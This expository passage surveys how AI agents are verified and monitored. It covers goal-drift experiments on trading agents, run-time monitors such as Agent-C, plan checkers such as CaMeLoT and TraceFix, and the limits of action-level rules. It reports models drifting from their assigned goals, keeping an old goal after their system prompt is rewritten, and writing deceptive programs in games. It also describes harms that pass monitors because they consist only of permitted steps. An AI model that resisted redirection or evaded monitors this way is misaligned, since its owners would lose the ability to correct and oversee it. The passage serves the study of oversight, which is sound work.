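PA places no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch generalised Löb's theorem to searches with limited resources and used the result to show that such programs can also cooperate without identical code. The search may still be too slow to be practical. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about ten trillion strings of ten symbols, and a useful proof would be far longer.

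Language models can read code without searching for proofs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs for games of this type and tested how well models predict and classify such programs. Over repeated games, the models wrote programs with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising strategies. Deception is possible even when the code is open, because a reader without a proof can misunderstand it. FairBot avoids this risk by defecting unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate.

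### Displayed code and running code

Barasz and colleagues single out one artificial feature of their setting, the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Bob has a reason to cheat. If he displays FairBot but runs a program that always defects, Alice's FairBot finds a proof that the displayed program cooperates, so it cooperates too, and Bob gets 3 instead of 2. The proof is correct, but it is about a program Bob isn't running. Alice cannot discover this by studying the displayed code, so she needs evidence about Bob's machine, perhaps from an inspector who loaded the program and sealed the case.

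B's later rewrites are a further problem, because B may work for years, whereas the Prisoner's Dilemma ends after one move. A proof about B's displayed program can cover the rewrites that the program makes, because they are part of its behavior. To make such a proof manageable, the hospital could restrict which code B may rewrite, an option mentioned in the reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff.

Suppose B can change everything except its gate. The gate accepts a new version only with a proof in PA that the version, while running, will never take a dose into the charging bay and will hand control only to versions the same gate has accepted. Each proof concerns one version, so the gate never has to prove that its own future proofs are sound, which avoids Löb's obstacle. Robot A, which uses PA+1, can trust every proof the gate accepts because both conditions are safety properties. If the first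 version meets the conditions, then by induction so does every later version. A can therefore prove that B will never take a dose into the charging bay, even if B rewrites its rules for changing goals.

However, B can never improve its gate, and A still has no guarantee that any dose will arrive. A's proof also assumes that B's machine runs the displayed code and that every change passes through the gate. If a technician loads a program through a service port, the proof no longer covers B.

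## Language-model agents and checking at run time

The gate in the previous section reads a program's code and searches for a proof about it. If a large language model chose robot B's actions, the code would contain little that the gate could use in a proof. A language model is a program that continues text. What it writes depends on billions of numbers that developers set by training, not on lines of code that specify when to drop a goal.

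Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a language-model agent as a model, a set of tools and a runtime that connects them. The agent works in a cycle:

1. The runtime sends the model a text containing its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model continues the text.
3. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as a request for a customer's order, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text and starts again.
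4. If it contains no tool call, the runtime shows it to the user and stops.

AJPF could look up an agent's goals in the interpreter's data, but a language-model agent has no separate record of its goals. The goal is a sentence in the instructions, and nothing in the cycle forces the model to act on it. The model reads those instructions in the same text as e-mails, tool results and the agent's own earlier replies, any of which can affect what it does next.

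The model's behaviour is a probability distribution over possible continuations. If a model chooses each piece of a word from 100,000 options, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible replies of 50 pieces, too many for any checker to try them all as AJPF tries every combination of percepts. Engineers often cannot see all the probabilities either, because commercial providers do not reveal them for every option.

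### Measuring goal drift

Researchers can still measure whether an agent keeps acting on its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They had language models manage a fictional investment fund's portfolio. The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the text, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served one of these goals at the expense of the other. The researchers then gave the agent news articles and e-mails arguing for the other goal, but none that directly ordered it to switch.

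The drift score measures how far the share of the budget that goes into the right stocks falls below the share in a run without such pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt simply stated the goal of maximising profit, the scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's only goal and told it to ignore emissions, removed nearly all of the drift.

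In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to minimising emissions. Even with the stronger prompt, agents drifted more the longer the first phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

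To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the text of the first phase. When they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions explains little of the drift. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that the agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

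*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeats the stock-trading experiment with newer models. It tests GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before acting). The score depends on the agent's current holdings, so an agent that drifts can return to a score of zero.

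| Test | Models that reliably followed the assigned goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure from news and e-mails | all except GPT-4o mini |
| taking over from a GPT-4o mini agent that has drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| taking over from GPT-4o mini after a temporary goal of 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 |
| a user message that contradicts the system prompt | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |

Most of the newer models resisted the pressure but often continued the drift of a weaker agent whose work they took over. Menon and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the record that one agent passes to another. Resistance in one test also did not reliably predict resistance in the others. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash withstood the news and e-mails but usually obeyed a user who contradicted the system prompt.

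In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An owner who wants to redirect such an agent has the same problem as with a blindly committed robot that ignores a cancellation.

These scores measure behaviour, so a high score does not prove that a goal has changed. After the temporary goal, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the ones they already held, which Menon and colleagues count as drift. Some of these models may have misunderstood the task. When GPT-5-mini took over from a drifting agent, it recovered reliably only if the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to serve the goal.

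A low score is not always good either. Menon and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated emergency department, where the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but the agent was under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most people would want the agent to drift in this setting. The models recovered more easily here after taking over from a drifting agent, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

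Such results can't reliably supply the probabilities of Bob's changes of mind in the trust game. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading test only ten times, and a model that drifts in a quarter of all runs would still show no drift in ten runs about 6% of the time. The probabilities also depend heavily on the history, as the takeover tests show, and nobody can test every history.

### A monitor for one rule

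Most formal methods for language-model agents check the agent's actions, because nobody can read its goal or list its possible replies. The agent affects the world only through tool calls and what it writes to the user. Each call consists of a tool's name and some arguments, so a monitor can check it before the tool runs.

Kamath and colleagues use the example of a customer-service agent for an online shop, which must not look up an order before it has authenticated the customer. With the weak until from Rao and Georgeff's commitment formulas, the rule is

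¬access W authenticated

or, aloud: the agent does not access order data unless authentication has succeeded first. A program can translate this formula into an automaton with three states:

| Current state | If authentication succeeds | If the agent accesses order data |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | go to Open | go to Violated |
| Open | stay | stay |
| Violated | stay | stay |

In one test case, a customer named Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a digital camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. A monitor that follows the automaton would handle the request like this:

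1. The model writes a call to the tool that retrieves order details.
2. The monitor reads the call before the tool runs. The automaton is in Locked, so this call would take it to Violated.
3. The monitor rejects the call and sends the model an error message. The automaton stays in Locked because the agent has not accessed anything.
4. The model writes a call that looks up the customer by e-mail address. The monitor allows it, and the tool returns a customer number, so the automaton moves to Open. If the tool had found no such customer, the automaton would have stayed in Locked.
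5. The model requests the order details again, and this time the monitor lets the call through.

The automaton is too simple for a real shop because its Open state lets the agent read anyone's order. Kamath and colleagues also require that the order exists and belongs to the customer the agent has authenticated. An automaton would need separate states for every customer to enforce this, so they write the rule as a logical formula with variables for customers and orders.

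### What a finite run can settle

A monitor only ever sees the part of a run that has already happened. For some properties this is enough to reach a final verdict, and for others it never is:

| Property | A finite run can refute it | A finite run can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No access before authentication | yes, at the first forbidden access | yes, when authentication succeeds |
| At most three refunds | yes, at the fourth | no |
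| The refund eventually arrives | no | yes, when it arrives |
| Every open ticket is eventually closed | no | no |

In the last row, the monitor can never reach a verdict. If a ticket is open, the agent might still close it, and if every ticket is closed, the agent might open another and leave it. The monitor can reach a verdict if the session has an end. Dantas and colleagues define safety for an agent's plan in terms of finite runs, and Kamath and colleagues add a marker to the record when the agent finishes. If a ticket is still open when the session ends, the rule has failed. The monitor can then report an error, but it can't make the agent close the ticket.

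The table omits "The agent still has the goal of maximising profits" because that isn't a property of the run. Suppose one agent buys profitable stocks because its instructions tell it to, and another because it is copying its own earlier purchases. Arike and colleagues suggest that such copying may be why some agents appear to resist pressure. As long as both agents make the same trades, every formula about trades has the same value for both, even if the monitor runs forever. The difference appears only when the goal requires a change of behaviour, as in the test with a temporary goal.

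A monitor could ask the agent what its goal is. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, the answers closely matched the drift scores. But the answers come from the model being checked and may not reflect its actual goal, which is why the researchers based their scores on trades. Fund managers could use the answers as a warning sign, but not as a guarantee that the goal hasn't changed.

### What recent systems guarantee

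Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce rules on the order of tool calls. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses Z3, a solver, to check whether any continuation of the record would satisfy the rules. If Z3 does not confirm that one would, Agent-C discards the call. With an open model, it can then return to an earlier point in the text and choose another likely continuation, but with most commercial models it has to prompt again from the start.

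Agent-C comes with a proof that if the record complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call Agent-C allows. The proof assumes nothing about the model's goals, so it also holds for a model whose goals have drifted.

On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, Agent-C raised compliance with the policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Full compliance is expected given the theorem, so the more informative result is the rise in the share of tasks completed within the policies, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The agents still failed at about a quarter or more of the tasks, because blocking wrong calls does not ensure that the model solves the customer's problem.

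Agent-C checks one call at a time, so an agent may do a lot of work before it reaches a step that the rules forbid. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead checks a complete plan before any tool runs. It builds on CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one language model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short Python program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts data from untrusted text such as e-mails. An ordinary interpreter then carries out the plan.

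This design restores something like an intention that a checker can read. The plan lists the steps the agent may take, though not why the model chose them. Text the agent reads later can change the data in the plan, and therefore which branch the interpreter follows, but it cannot add steps. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite-state model and gives it to nuXmv, a model checker. If the plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the counterexample back to the first language model to get a better plan.

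With the whole plan available, CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, such as

AG (create-ticket → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

which requires that on every path, whenever the agent creates a ticket for a security incident, it eventually resolves the incident or passes it to specialists. The check can be too strict. CaMeLoT's models allow a loop to repeat any number of times, so they include runs that the real program cannot produce, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this may block some safe plans.

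The researchers tested CaMeLoT on seven rules for a security team and seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express, so the result shows what kinds of rules can be written in CaMeLoT but doesn't measure how often real plans are unsafe. CaMeLoT could also check 22 of CaMeL's 28 existing policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check them at run time.

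Agents working together can get stuck even when each follows its own rules. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies the protocol by which agents exchange messages and take turns with shared resources. A language model drafts the protocol, the model checker TLC searches it for errors, and the language model repairs it using the counterexamples. Where an agent has a choice, such as whether to approve a document or ask for revisions, the protocol lists the options and TLC explores all of them. The result therefore holds whatever the agent prefers, as long as it picks a listed option.

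TLC verified the protocols for all 48 test tasks, 30 of them at the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. The main property it checks is freedom from deadlock, where no agent can act because each is waiting for something. TraceFix does not check liveness or whether the agents do the task well.

The agents receive the verified protocol as text in their prompts, and they may depart from it. A run-time monitor rejects messages and requests for resources that the protocol never uses, but it doesn't enforce the order of the steps. Xia and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, using GPT-5-mini for 432 runs of each:

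| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| protocol in the prompts, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| protocol in the prompts, without these checks | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| a mediator handles all messages and resources | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| agents only chat with one another | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The agents in the first row got stuck in 8.8% of runs even though TLC had proved that their protocol could not deadlock. The proof doesn't guarantee that agents follow the protocol, and Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took steps in the wrong order. The mediator prevented more of these failures, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed, so it completed far fewer tasks. In a separate comparison on 15 tasks, all with the monitor, verifying the protocols reduced the share of runs in which agents got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%.

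Agents that negotiate have conflicting interests as well as separate tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) place a monitor between the agents to check each message against the rules of the negotiation. For example, an agent may not change the deadline, and only the auctioneer may see a bid before the auction closes. The monitor blocks messages that break the rules and flags offers that look like mistakes.

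The highest bidder in the auction wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do. The item was worth 40, 65 and 90 to the three agents. In 30 trials with each of two models, the agent that valued it at 90 always won. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time it played this agent, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once. A model may therefore not bid honestly even when, in theory, doing so is in its interest. The monitor cannot enforce honest bidding, because only the bidder knows what the item is worth to it.

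In a bargaining task, the monitor nearly halved the standard deviation of outcomes for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.152 to 0.083. For Llama 4 Scout, the change from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be due to chance. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao offer no proof about their monitor, so these trials are their only evidence.

The guarantees depend on different things:

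| System | What it is meant to ensure | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | no tool call breaks the rules | the tools' data are consistent, and no other process changes them |
| CaMeLoT | no path through the plan breaks the rules | the model of the plan covers everything the interpreter can do |
| TraceFix | the protocol has no deadlocks | queues of messages stay within a set limit, and agents follow the steps |
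| Negotiation monitor | no message that breaks a hard rule reaches the other agent | every message passes through the monitor |

### Rules on actions and their critics

The main argument for rules on actions is that they work regardless of the agent's goals. A rule works equally well on an agent whose goals have drifted, that misread its instructions, or that never had the right goal, but only for actions that the monitor detects.

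Critics answer that harm can consist entirely of permitted steps. In the stock-trading experiments, for example, every purchase by a drifting agent was an ordinary trade. A monitor that checked whether the agent was authorised to trade would have approved these purchases even when the portfolio had moved completely to the wrong goal. A rule requiring the agent to keep 90% of its money in profitable stocks would catch the drift, but only because the simulation divides all stocks into two groups in advance. In a real market, the fund would want the agent to work out which stocks will be profitable.

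Blocking individual actions may also leave the task undone. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the verifier tax. Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are far better, possibly because it blocks every call that breaks its rules and steers the model towards a permitted one. The two studies may also differ in their rules and models, so the size of the verifier tax remains uncertain.

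Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by 65%. They also found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They gave the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of their nine main claims, which means that further studies will probably produce substantially different figures.

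The rules may be incomplete or wrong. The shop's policy in English requires the agent to identify the customer by e-mail address, or by name and postcode, before any task. Kamath and colleagues' example formula accepts only the e-mail address and covers only one tool. A customer who gave a name and postcode would have to identify herself again, and the shop would need more rules for its other tools. One of the seven security rules requires every plan to isolate the suspect computer, so it would reject a plan that correctly dismisses a false alarm.

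Language models could write the rules, but they often get the meaning wrong, as the benchmark on planning tasks showed. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model only fill in templates, such as "b only after a" or "a requires eventual b". Ordinary code then turns the filled-in templates into formulas and rejects any that name a nonexistent tool. The formulas are always well formed, but the model can still pick the wrong template or leave out a rule the user needed.

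Much of the disagreement depends on whether people can describe the harm in terms of tool calls and data that a monitor can read. They can describe unauthorised access to an order this way. But nobody has an equally precise description of managing a fund as its owners would wish, so an agent could abandon that goal without breaking any rule.
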